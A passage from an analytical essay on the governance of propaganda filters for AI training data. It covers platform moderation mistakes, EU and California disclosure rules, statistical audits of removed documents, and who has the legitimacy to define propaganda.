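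Users noticed Twitter's block immediately because their posts failed. Facebook showed the story to fewer people while it waited for fact-checkers. Users who shared the link there could not easily tell, and the public knew because Facebook announced it. Down-weighting a document in a corpus is also hard to detect because nothing visibly fails.

In April 2023 Twitter, by then under Elon Musk, labelled the American public radio network NPR "US state-affiliated media". Twitter's published definition required government control over editorial content, and had named NPR and the BBC as examples of publicly funded outlets that didn't qualify. According to NPR's own report, carried by Michigan Public as *Twitter removes all labels about government ties from NPR and other outlets* (2023), NPR has a yearly budget of $300 million and gets less than 1% of it from the Corporation for Public Broadcasting,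 which distributes federal money.

Within days, Twitter changed NPR's label to "Government-funded Media" and also applied it to the BBC and Voice of America, Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk changes NPR's Twitter label to 'Government-funded Media'*. NPR left the platform. On 20 April Twitter dropped all such labels, and Musk told an NPR reporter that his biographer, Walter Isaacson, had suggested dropping them.

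Anyone could see this mistake by comparing the label on NPR's account with the published definition. But Twitter went too far in correcting it by also removing the labels from RT and the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Twitter's page defining the labels also disappeared, which made its past decisions harder to check.

The fourth mistake was the hardest to find. In January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States invited people to discuss the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which the US, the EU and Turkey classify as a terrorist organization. An automated system flagged the post, and a moderator removed it on 12 February under Facebook's rule against supporting dangerous people and organizations. The Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation* reports that Facebook, which owned Instagram, told the user it lacked the staff to review an appeal,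 though a second moderator did check the post and upheld the removal. The user then appealed to the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who can overrule the company.

While preparing its reply to the Board, Facebook found internal guidance from 2017 that allowed such discussions. Its staff had written the guidance partly out of concern about Öcalan's imprisonment, then failed to transfer it to a new review system in 2018. Facebook restored the post in April 2021, and the Board overturned the original decision that July.

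Facebook had never published the exception, so users couldn't cite it when they complained. The company learned of the mistake only because one user kept appealing. It told the Board that it couldn't determine how many other posts it had wrongly removed in those three years. A developer can avoid that problem by recording which version of which rule it used to remove each document.

### The Santa Clara Principles and the Oversight Board

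In May 2018 a coalition of organizations, advocates and academics published the Santa Clara Principles, a set of minimum standards for platforms that remove posts or suspend accounts. According to Benton Institute's *The Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation*, a platform should publish the number of posts and accounts it acts against, explain its rules to everyone, tell each affected user the reason for a decision, and let users appeal. By these standards, Twitter failed to give proper notice in the *New York Post* case, and Facebook mishandled the first appeal over the Öcalan post.

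The Oversight Board adds a second stage of appeal, which works as follows:

1. The user first appeals to the company, now called Meta.
2. If that fails, the user can appeal to the Board, which selects a small number of cases and assigns each to a panel.
3. The user and the company explain their positions, and members of the public can comment. The Öcalan case drew 12 comments.
4. The panel compares the decision with the company's rules, its stated values and international human rights standards.
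5. The panel upholds or reverses the decision and publishes its reasons. Meta has seven days to carry out the ruling, Fortune (2022) reported.

The panel can also recommend rule changes. Meta doesn't have to adopt them, but it has to respond. In the Öcalan case, Facebook restored the lost guidance the following month, according to Engadget's *Facebook restores policy it 'lost' three years ago*.

Facebook's automated classifiers could learn from its past removals and repeat the moderators' mistake even after the moderators had the right guidance. The Board therefore recommended that Facebook take the mistaken removals out of the classifiers' training data where necessary. A developer who corrects a propaganda label should do the same with the old label.

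### Applying these standards to a corpus

**Notice** is the hardest part to copy because a crawled page has no account the developer could message, and its site may have closed years ago.

The developer could instead offer a public search page where a publisher enters a domain and sees how many of its pages each filtering step removed. For example, a newspaper might find that the developer collected 12,000 of its pages and removed 7,000 as duplicates, 1,500 for low quality and 900 as propaganda. Without this breakdown, the newspaper might mistake the removal of duplicates for a political decision. The search page is a weaker safeguard than a message to the publisher, because the publisher has to know that it exists.

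A developer using a blocklist can easily give reasons for each entry by recording who recommended blocking the domain, when and on what evidence. A classifier produces only a score. The developer can explain how the classifier works by publishing the definition of propaganda, the annotators' guidelines and the cut-off, but this doesn't explain why a particular article scored 0.83. A language model could write an explanation for each article, but that explanation might have little to do with what raised the score.

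**Appeals** are impractical for individual articles but workable for whole domains. Suppose the invented newspaper objects to the 900 removals. Someone who didn't help build the filter could read a random sample of 100 removed pages. If 40 were acceptable, the developer could exempt the site or retrain the classifier, though either change would help the newspaper only from the next model onwards. Readers and researchers should be able to appeal too, because some publishers have closed and others may be afraid to identify themselves.

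Propagandists would also appeal, and could use the answers to learn how to get past the filter. Facebook kept some of its rules private for a similar reason. The Board understood the concern, but found that hiding important exceptions had allowed the Öcalan mistake to go unnoticed. A developer could publish its definition of propaganda and all exceptions, and share the classifier only with auditors.

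**Published counts** are the easiest practice to carry over to training data, because filtering software can record what it removes. The Board asked Facebook for error rates by region and language, and a developer could report the same breakdown. Anthropic already publishes content moderation figures under EU rules, but they cover use of Claude.ai, not documents filtered from a corpus. The Board also wanted notices to state whether a government had asked for a removal. Developers could publish such requests, which would help with the problem of proof that defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri*.

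The developer can keep dated versions of its lists and rules, and state which version it used for each model. A publisher could then tell whether a correction came before or after a particular model was trained.

TildeOpen, the European model with a filter for Russian propaganda, meets only some of these standards. Bergmanis and colleagues published the share of Russian documents they removed by topic and the four themes they used. They also link to the Latvian media council's public list of restricted websites. A Russian-language newspaper in Riga could check that list but not Tilde's custom lists, and it couldn't find out whether the topic filter had deleted its history pages. The paper doesn't describe any way to appeal.

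### The EU's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the requirement since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

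On the form, the developer names large public datasets and its own crawlers, and gives the languages covered and the approximate amount of data. The amounts are given in very broad ranges, such as "1 billion to 10 trillion tokens" for text. The developer must also list the top 10% of the domains it crawled itself, ranked by amount of content, though small companies can list fewer.

A developer could fill in the whole form truthfully without mentioning a propaganda filter. The question about removed content covers only material that is illegal under EU law, and most propaganda is legal. Another question covers how the developer selected parts of a large public dataset, but the answer need only give the "general approach", so "quality filtering" might be enough.

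The list of domains doesn't fill this gap. It covers sites whose text the developer used, so it omits blocked newspapers, but it also omits any newspaper too small to be in the top 10%. The developer doesn't have to list sites whose text it got through Common Crawl.

The Commission also recommends that developers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they used content from a particular domain. Disclosure is voluntary and meant for copyright disputes, but developers could use the same system to tell a publisher how many of its pages a propaganda filter had removed.

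### What developers have published in the EU

Large developers were slow to comply. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, plus a Microsoft document that resembled the form.

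They graded these five documents on 242 points. The document for Apertus, a public Swiss model, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's got 33% and 25%. Where the form asks about data collected from the web, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. By early December 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker linked to the same research, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but didn't have it. The table shows some of its grades, from A+ to F. "Transparency" covers how clear and complete the information is, and "usefulness" whether people can find it, understand it and act on it.

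| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

These grades measure how well a developer completed the form, so even an A+ doesn't mean it disclosed its political filtering. In August the lab reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled (AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026)). Most listed Common Crawl without stating which crawls they had used, so outsiders couldn't look up the original pages.

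OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a typical example. OpenAI describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety" but doesn't define "quality" or "safety". Instead of the domain names requested on the form, OpenAI lists categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". The summary doesn't mention political filtering, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI does any.

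But OpenAI does name one outside list, the US Trade Representative's list of piracy markets, which it consults when deciding which sites to exclude for copyright infringement. A developer that used a list of state media or a company's news ratings could name its source in the same way.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Enforcement may produce fuller summaries, but developers would still not have to say whether they removed lawful political text unless the Commission changed the form.

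### California's AB 2013

California's law comes closer to covering a propaganda filter. AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, required developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data by 1 January 2026. The documentation must cover modifications to the datasets, according to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. Removing propaganda would seem to count, since developers must state whether they cleaned or processed the data, and for what purpose.

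However, the law requires only a "high-level summary", and a developer could describe almost any filter as improving quality or safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents that address the law. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's as a short summary that touches on each of the 12 required categories, and Anthropic's as more structured. Both companies gave broad descriptions and avoided details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

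The law sets no penalty of its own, according to Mondaq, and xAI sued to overturn it shortly before it took effect. Like the EU's form, the law doesn't require developers to publish error rates or let anyone inspect the documents they remove.

### How an outside audit could work

An audit can check what a summary leaves out, because the auditor reads some of the documents that the filter removed. It could have six steps:

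1. **Fix the list.** The developer makes a complete list of the documents that the propaganda filter removed, leaving out those removed as spam or duplicates. It then publishes a digital fingerprint of the list, a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry.
2. **Draw the sample.** The auditor picks documents from the list at random. If the developer picked them, it could leave out the embarrassing ones.
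3. **Hide the filter's decisions.** The auditor mixes in documents that the filter kept. Readers who know that the filter removed everything in front of them may look for reasons to agree with it.
4. **Relabel the documents.** Several people read each document in its original language and apply the developer's published definition. They should come from different political camps and, for a text about an international dispute, from more than one country.
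5. **Count the errors.** The auditor counts clear errors, which readers from every camp call acceptable, separately from disputed documents.
6. **Publish the result.** The report gives the error rate with its margin, the readers' backgrounds and the developer's reply.

Suppose the auditor samples 1,000 removed documents and finds 50 clear errors. The error rate is 5%, but another random sample would probably give a slightly different number. The usual formula for a 95% margin is:

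margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the error rate and n is the number of documents in the sample. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%. If the filter removed 10 million documents, probably between 360,000 and 640,000 of them were removed by mistake.

This 5% is the share of removed documents that were acceptable, not the false positive rate. If the corpus originally had 200 million documents, nearly all of them acceptable, the false positive rate would be about 0.26%. A developer could quote either number, so the report should give both.

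The margin of error depends almost entirely on sample size, not corpus size. A sample of 1,000 gives about the same margin of error for 10 million removed documents as for 10 billion. Halving the margin requires a sample four times as large.

Results for smaller groups are much less certain. If 100 of the 1,000 documents were in Ukrainian and 5 of those were errors, the error rate would again be 5%, but the true rate for Ukrainian could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. (This range is a Wilson interval, because the simple formula is unreliable for so few errors.) An auditor who wants to compare languages or political sides therefore needs a large sample from each.

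The margin also doesn't account for disagreement between readers. If they disputed another 80 documents, the error rate would be 5% if none of those were mistakes and 13% if all of them were. That gap is far wider than the statistical margin, and a larger sample wouldn't close it.

An audit like this tests whether the filter follows the developer's definition. If the developer defines propaganda as anything from a state-controlled outlet, removing an accurate RT article about football counts as correct. Readers could also say whether they think the article should have stayed, but the auditor should report those answers separately.

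### Finding what the filter missed

Propaganda that the filter missed is scattered through the documents it kept. In the earlier CulturaX example, it makes up about 0.175% of those documents, so a random sample of 1,000 has a 17% chance of containing none.

Even if a sample of 1,000 documents contained no cases, the filter could still have missed more than 500,000 of the 177 million documents left in the corpus. When a sample of n documents contains no cases, the true rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ n, which is 0.3% here.

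An auditor would need about 55,000 documents to measure a rate of 0.175% to within a fifth of its value. If three people each spent two minutes on every document, they would need 5,500 hours in total, or about three years' work for one person. Checking the sample of 1,000 removed documents the same way would take 100 hours in total.

An auditor can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from documents that scored just below the cut-off, but this only helps to find near misses. If the classifier doesn't recognize a certain kind of propaganda, documents containing it will score low and the auditor will rarely see them.

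Starting with known examples takes less work. An auditor could take 1,000 scripted articles that other researchers have identified, confirm that they were in the corpus before filtering, and count how many remain afterwards. If 400 remain, the filter's recall for this kind of text is 60%, give or take 3 points. The test is valid only if the developer did not use the same articles to train the classifier. An auditor would also learn little from it about campaigns that nobody has discovered yet.

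### What open corpora allow

Outsiders can test whether a closed model has memorized a text, which can show that the text was in the corpus but not that a filter removed something. They can check an open corpus directly. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training mix for its Olmo models and much of the code that produced it, so a publisher can search the mix for its own domain.

Auditors can also trace missing pages through Common Crawl, whose index lists the pages it has archived from a given site. They can download those pages, run them through the published filtering code, and see which step removes each one. This would take enormous computing resources for all 252.6 billion documents in the Olmo 3 pool, but it is practical for a few hundred news sites. Some pages will be missing only because the team didn't select them for the final mix.

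Olmo 3's developers don't describe using a propaganda filter, so their corpus doesn't test one. A developer who did use one could still publish enough information to allow the same kind of check. Publishing the removed articles might break copyright law or the EU's ban on Russian outlets, but the developer could publish each removed page's web address, crawl date and score, along with the rule that removed it. Auditors could then get the text from Common Crawl, and an exiled news site could find out whether the filter had removed its reporting.

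## Who has a right to decide

An audit can show that a filter follows its published definition of propaganda, but it can't show that the developer had the right to choose that definition for everyone who uses the model. This question of legitimacy would remain even if the filter made no mistakes. Some people would avoid it by not filtering political text.

### Is an unfiltered corpus neutral?

A raw web crawl is already the result of other people's decisions, so leaving it as it is would not be a neutral alternative to giving someone the authority to decide what counts as propaganda. Governments pay for newspapers and delete criticism, publishers block crawlers, and many people have never had the money or the freedom to publish anything. Hendrix, in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, warns that if developers barely check their crawls, authoritarian governments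 will go on benefiting from their investment in state media.

No developer trains on the raw web, and even routine steps such as removing duplicates change how much of each kind of political text remains.

Defenders of leaving political text alone can reply that developers bear more responsibility for what they remove than for imbalances they leave in place. Many moral philosophers think causing a harm is worse than letting one happen. A developer who deletes an exiled reporter's article causes that loss, while one who trains on a skewed crawl lets other people's choices stand. The web's imbalances also come from millions of people with conflicting aims, whereas a filter applies one company's judgement to everything.

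Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, makes a similar point about COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending. The head of the company that makes COMPAS could affect bail decisions in dozens of places at once by telling engineers to use a different idea of fairness. Before such software existed, nobody could do that without going through legislatures and courts.

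The reply is good, but it gets weaker once a developer knows what the corpus contains. Waight and colleagues have shown how to measure state-coordinated text, and a developer who measures it and still trains on it has also made a choice. Deleting text still needs a stronger justification than keeping it, because the developer could delete the wrong article. A developer who keeps the text should at least publish the results of the measurement.

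### Five tests of authority

Lazar distinguishes three questions about power: whether it serves a good purpose, whether the people who hold it use it in the right way, and whether they are the right people to hold it. Making a propaganda filter accurate could settle only the first question.

These questions matter most when someone governs, which for Lazar means setting and enforcing an institution's rules. He includes social media companies that shape what people read. A company whose model has a few hundred users hardly governs anyone, but one whose chatbot has hundreds of millions might, even if the filter changes each answer only slightly, because small effects on many people add up.

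Competence is the obvious test of who should decide. Whoever filters Ukrainian news should be able to read Ukrainian and tell a quotation from an endorsement. Philosophers disagree about whether using power wisely is enough to justify having it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund answered those who think it is by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Lazar also rejects their view.

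Impartiality is an equally old requirement. In the 17th century, John Locke argued that people need a common judge because they are biased in their own cases. In *Digital constitutionalism*, Suzor (2016) applies the rule of law to online platforms, asking whether they treat users equally and enforce their rules fairly. He found that the terms of service of 15 large platforms did poorly by such standards.

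The people affected should also have consented or have someone to represent them. Lazar holds that the right to govern comes from democratic authorization. Suzor doubts that accepting terms of service is meaningful consent, because the terms give the company almost unlimited discretion and a user who objects can only leave.

Whoever decides should also give reasons that opponents could accept. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that citizens settling fundamental political questions should rely on reasons that people with other religions and philosophies could reasonably accept. He called this public reason. Rawls was writing about states, but *Facebook's 'Oversight Board'* (Douek, 2019) makes a related argument about platforms, that public reasoning can help people accept rules they disagree with. For example, a ministry's supporters could accept a developer removing an article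 because the ministry had secretly written it, but not because it defended the wrong side.

Whoever decides what counts as propaganda should be open to correction. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who silence an opinion assume they are infallible, because they settle the question for others without letting them hear the other side. He accepted that governments have to act on uncertain beliefs, but thought this was justified only if everyone else stayed free to prove them wrong. An article filtered out of training data stays online, so its author isn't silenced, but if the developer keeps no record of what the filter removed, nobody can prove that a removal was wrong.

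Lazar adds that authority has to be public, and gives the example of a town that appoints 100 litter wardens by a secret random draw and keeps no record. When a warden tells a passer-by to pick up some rubbish, the passer-by can't check whether this person is a warden, so the town has failed to give its wardens any authority. A developer that chose a fair panel to define propaganda but kept the panel secret would fail in the same way.

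### The developer as editor

Newspaper editors decide what to print without a vote, and developers can claim the same freedom to choose training data. *Moody v. NetChoice* gives that claim some legal support in the United States. The best argument for this freedom is that a government might otherwise make the choice. Competition can also restrain developers. Drawing on interviews and internal documents from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, Klonick (2018) concluded in *The New Governors* that the platforms moderated posts mainly because they needed to meet users' expectations.

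But the right to speak without government interference doesn't include a right to govern other people. Klonick quotes Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, calling his company "more like a government than a traditional company". She found that users had almost no direct power over it, and that a company trying to please most users has a reason to remove unpopular views. Users of a filtered model have even less power, because they can't see what is missing and so don't know when to leave. The exiled reporter whose article the filter deleted may never have been a customer.

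Suzor describes how Facebook promised in 2009 that user votes on changes to its terms would be binding if more than 30% of active users took part. In the 2012 vote, 88% of the 668,872 voters opposed the proposed changes. But turnout was less than 1% of Facebook's billion or so users, and the threshold required roughly 300 million voters. The company went ahead with the changes and stopped holding binding votes.

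### Raters, governments and courts

Professional fact-checkers and raters probably have the strongest claim to competence, but they often disagree. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had three fact-checkers spend up to 30 minutes researching each of 207 articles. All three chose the same label, such as "true" or "misleading", for 49.3% of the articles. The accuracy scores they gave the articles had an average correlation of 0.69 on non-political articles and 0.56 on political ones.

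Nobody authorized these experts to decide for the public either. This matters more once a developer turns advice from a rater such as NewsGuard into a blocklist.

Elected governments have the authority that raters lack, but a government that defines propaganda also decides whether its own messages count, as in the state rules described earlier. Minorities may also lose every vote, and an election gives a government no authority over readers abroad.

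Independent courts are good at being impartial and giving reasons, but they apply laws that other people wrote and can't act until someone complains. Douek (2022) argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that reviewing moderation decisions one at a time produces "accountability theatre", because the choices that matter most come earlier. In a propaganda filter, those choices are the definition of propaganda, the labels and the cut-off, and a newspaper could win an appeal without changing any of them.

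Meta's Oversight Board, which works much like a court, has a similar weakness. In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, Douek (2024) credits the board with real independence and useful reforms but doubts that these make Meta's power legitimate.

### How well politically balanced crowds judge articles

A developer could instead ask ordinary people from different political camps to decide. Allen and colleagues tested whether such people are competent. They recruited 1,128 Americans online and showed each the headline and opening of 20 articles from a set of 207 supplied by Facebook. Facebook's software had flagged many of the 207 as possibly false or misleading.

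The researchers then averaged the ratings of small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When people could see the publisher's name, groups of eight agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Groups of 22 did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.66. When a group of 26 rated one true article and one that wasn't true, it gave the true one the higher score 86% of the time.

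Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did. But all-Democrat groups weren't significantly more accurate than politically balanced ones, so balancing the groups reduced accuracy little, if at all.

Ten ratings cost about $0.90 per article. At that price, labelling 20,000 training examples would cost a developer $18,000, and checking the 12.1 million documents that the loosest cut-off removed in the CulturaX example would cost about $11 million. Reading whole articles would take longer and cost more. Crowds are therefore better suited to labelling examples and settling disputes than to reading a whole corpus.

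The results have limits. The groups did worst on articles that the fact-checkers also disagreed about, which are the ones a developer most needs help with. Participants also judged only accuracy, which doesn't settle whether an article is propaganda, because much propaganda is accurate. In the classic experiment on crowds, fairgoers guessed the weight of an ox well. Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* points out that false stories, unlike the ox, are designed to fool the people rating them. Allen and colleagues also warn that their method suits the United States, where the two camps are about the same size. Elsewhere, a majority could rate falsehoods about a minority as true.

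### The Community Notes rule

Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X, follow a rule meant to prevent a majority from deciding alone. Until March 2022, a note needed a simple majority of raters, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). Since then it has needed support from people with different points of view.

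X doesn't ask raters about their politics. Its software infers their viewpoints from how they rated earlier notes. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the main formula:

predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Raters give a note 1 if they find it helpful, 0.5 if somewhat helpful and 0 if not helpful. Suppose the average rating is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and the two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1. If the +1 camp gives a note 1 and the −1 camp gives it 0, a note viewpoint of 0.5 accounts for the whole difference, and the note's helpfulness is 0. If both camps give it 1, its viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.5. X publishes a note only if its helpfulness is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, among other conditions.

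The software also treats every note as if it started with about nine extra ratings that pull its helpfulness towards zero. In the example, even a note that everyone liked would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40. This makes it harder for a small group of friends to raise a note's score, but it also delays good notes.

The notes that pass seem to be accurate. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be correct. But few notes pass:

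- *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) found that over four years, 8.3% of notes reached "Helpful" status, while 87.7% stayed in the "Needs More Ratings" category.
- *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share rated helpful had mostly been falling since May 2024.
- Laprevotte counted 91,670 published notes among 857,256 written between November 2025 and August 2026, or 10.7%. He cites an average delay of 26 hours after the original post, by which time most people who will see a misleading post have seen it.
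- *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that 54% of pending notes had fewer than 10 ratings, which is in effect the minimum for publication. AI systems now write notes too, so people's time for rating them is the scarce resource.

A training-data filter could use the same rule and remove a document only if people who usually disagree with each other agree that it is propaganda. The delay would hardly matter, because a developer can wait weeks for labels. Low coverage would matter more, since most disputed documents would stay in the corpus. In the earlier example of two columns about sending weapons to Ukraine, a majority vote removed the minority's column, but this rule would keep both.

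That default seems right for deletion, which needs the stronger justification, but it would leave in a lot of real propaganda whenever one camp likes it. Raters can also manipulate the rule. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes. A developer can reduce this risk by choosing raters at random, as Allen and colleagues recommend, instead of letting volunteers pick what to rate.

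### Asking the public to write the rules

Panels can also help write the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. *C3AI* (2025) summarizes the procedure:

1. Members of the public proposed guidelines for AI behaviour and voted on them.
2. The researchers selected guidelines based on the votes.
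3. They grouped and rewrote these by hand to form a "constitution", a list of principles.
4. They trained a model to follow the constitution and evaluated it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as a step towards more democratic AI, since the resulting model performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own principles. It also objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. A majority of Americans could approve a definition of propaganda that covers most of what another country's newspapers print.

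The organizers also kept a good deal of influence. According to the list of contributions in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), four researchers turned the public's statements into principles. In a propaganda filter, rewording "hides who wrote it" as "comes from a state source" would change which documents the filter removes. The participants should therefore approve the final wording and see how it applies to real articles.

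Later exercises included people from more countries. Meta held a forum on chatbots in 2023 with more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and in 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world about its rules for model behaviour. Both projects dealt with how chatbots should behave rather than what they should learn from. A developer could ask a similar panel about training data.

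### People outside the developer's country

A panel of Democrats and Republicans is balanced only on questions that divide them. If both groups dislike a foreign government, they may agree to remove everything that defends it, and under the Community Notes rule their agreement would count as a sign of fairness. Tilde's filter for Russian text raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

One answer is to give a say to everyone a decision affects, wherever they live. For a filter on Russian text, that would include people who read Russian in Russia, Kazakhstan and Israel. It would also include Ukrainians, because a model's answers about the war concern them whatever language they read.

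Meta had to consider such problems when it planned to take its own version of Community Notes abroad. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, an opinion from March 2026, warns that the software reduces a society's disagreements to a single scale. The software finds whichever split best explains the ratings, which an expert told the Board could even be support for a particular football star. In a country divided by religion, language and caste, it may miss the division that leads to violence. Misleading notes about a minority could then pass because the majority groups agree on them.

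The Board also advised Meta not to begin in repressive countries until it could show that contributors would stay anonymous. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* states that the company is partly carrying out the Board's first recommendation.

This advice creates a dilemma for a propaganda filter. People in Belarus can't safely tell a panel that state television lies, but a panel of only exiles would leave out Belarusians who support the government. A developer could recruit both groups anonymously, publish their results separately, and admit that neither sample represents the country.

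### Many models with different corpora

Perhaps nobody needs to decide for everyone. Each developer could choose its own training data, and people could choose between the models. This fits Mill's argument well, because one developer's mistake would not affect all users, and people could expose it by comparing the models' answers. It also suits languages and cultures that a large American or Chinese company may neglect.

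But the models would have to differ in practice, and many developers start from the same public datasets. Training a large model also costs too much for most communities. People who can choose a model may pick one that agrees with them. Klonick describes the same problem on social media, where companies have a reason to show users only what they like.

Variety also helps only people who are free to choose. Someone whose government blocks foreign chatbots can only use ones trained on what that government allows. Elsewhere, users would need to know how each developer filters its training data to choose between them, and most developers don't publish that.

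### Whom the public trusts

In surveys, people disagree about whom to trust with decisions about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, published in October 2025, a median of 55% of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The medians were 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Earlier that year, about six in ten Americans told Pew that they had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, and nearly as many doubted that companies would develop and use it responsibly.

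Fact-checkers have a similar problem. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which half of Americans, and 70% of Republicans, thought fact-checkers were biased.

The Pew questions were about AI in general, and people might answer differently about training data. Trust also doesn't prove that a decider deserves it, since a government can win trust by controlling the news. But trust still matters. Suzor argues in *Lawless* that people who exercise power have legitimacy only because others collectively give it to them. A company that most people distrust can't assume they have given it legitimacy.

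### Comparing the candidates

| Decider | Competence | Impartiality | Consent or representation | Reasons | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Technical | Has commercial interests | Users can leave, but publishers have no say | Optional | Only if the developer agrees |
| Professional raters | High on facts | Disputed | None | Often published | Complaints to the rater |
| Elected government | Varies | Poor on its own publicity | Good at home, none abroad | Public laws, often vague | Elections and courts |
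| Independent courts | High on law | High | Indirect | Written judgments | Appeals |
| Mixed panels | Good on accuracy, untested on propaganda | Good between the camps included | Depends on who takes part | Only if the panel has to explain itself | A new panel |
| Many models | Varies | Varies | Only for people free to choose | Optional | Switching models |

No candidate passes every test, but the work can be divided. A mixed panel, including people who read the relevant language, could choose the definition and label the disputed examples. The developer could then build and run the filter, and outside auditors could check it. Governments could leave the definition to the panel but require developers to disclose their filters, and courts could enforce that requirement.

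The developer would still choose the panel's members and decide whether to follow its advice. To give the panel real authority, the developer would have to publish how it chose the members and commit in advance to accepting their decisions, including those it dislikes.
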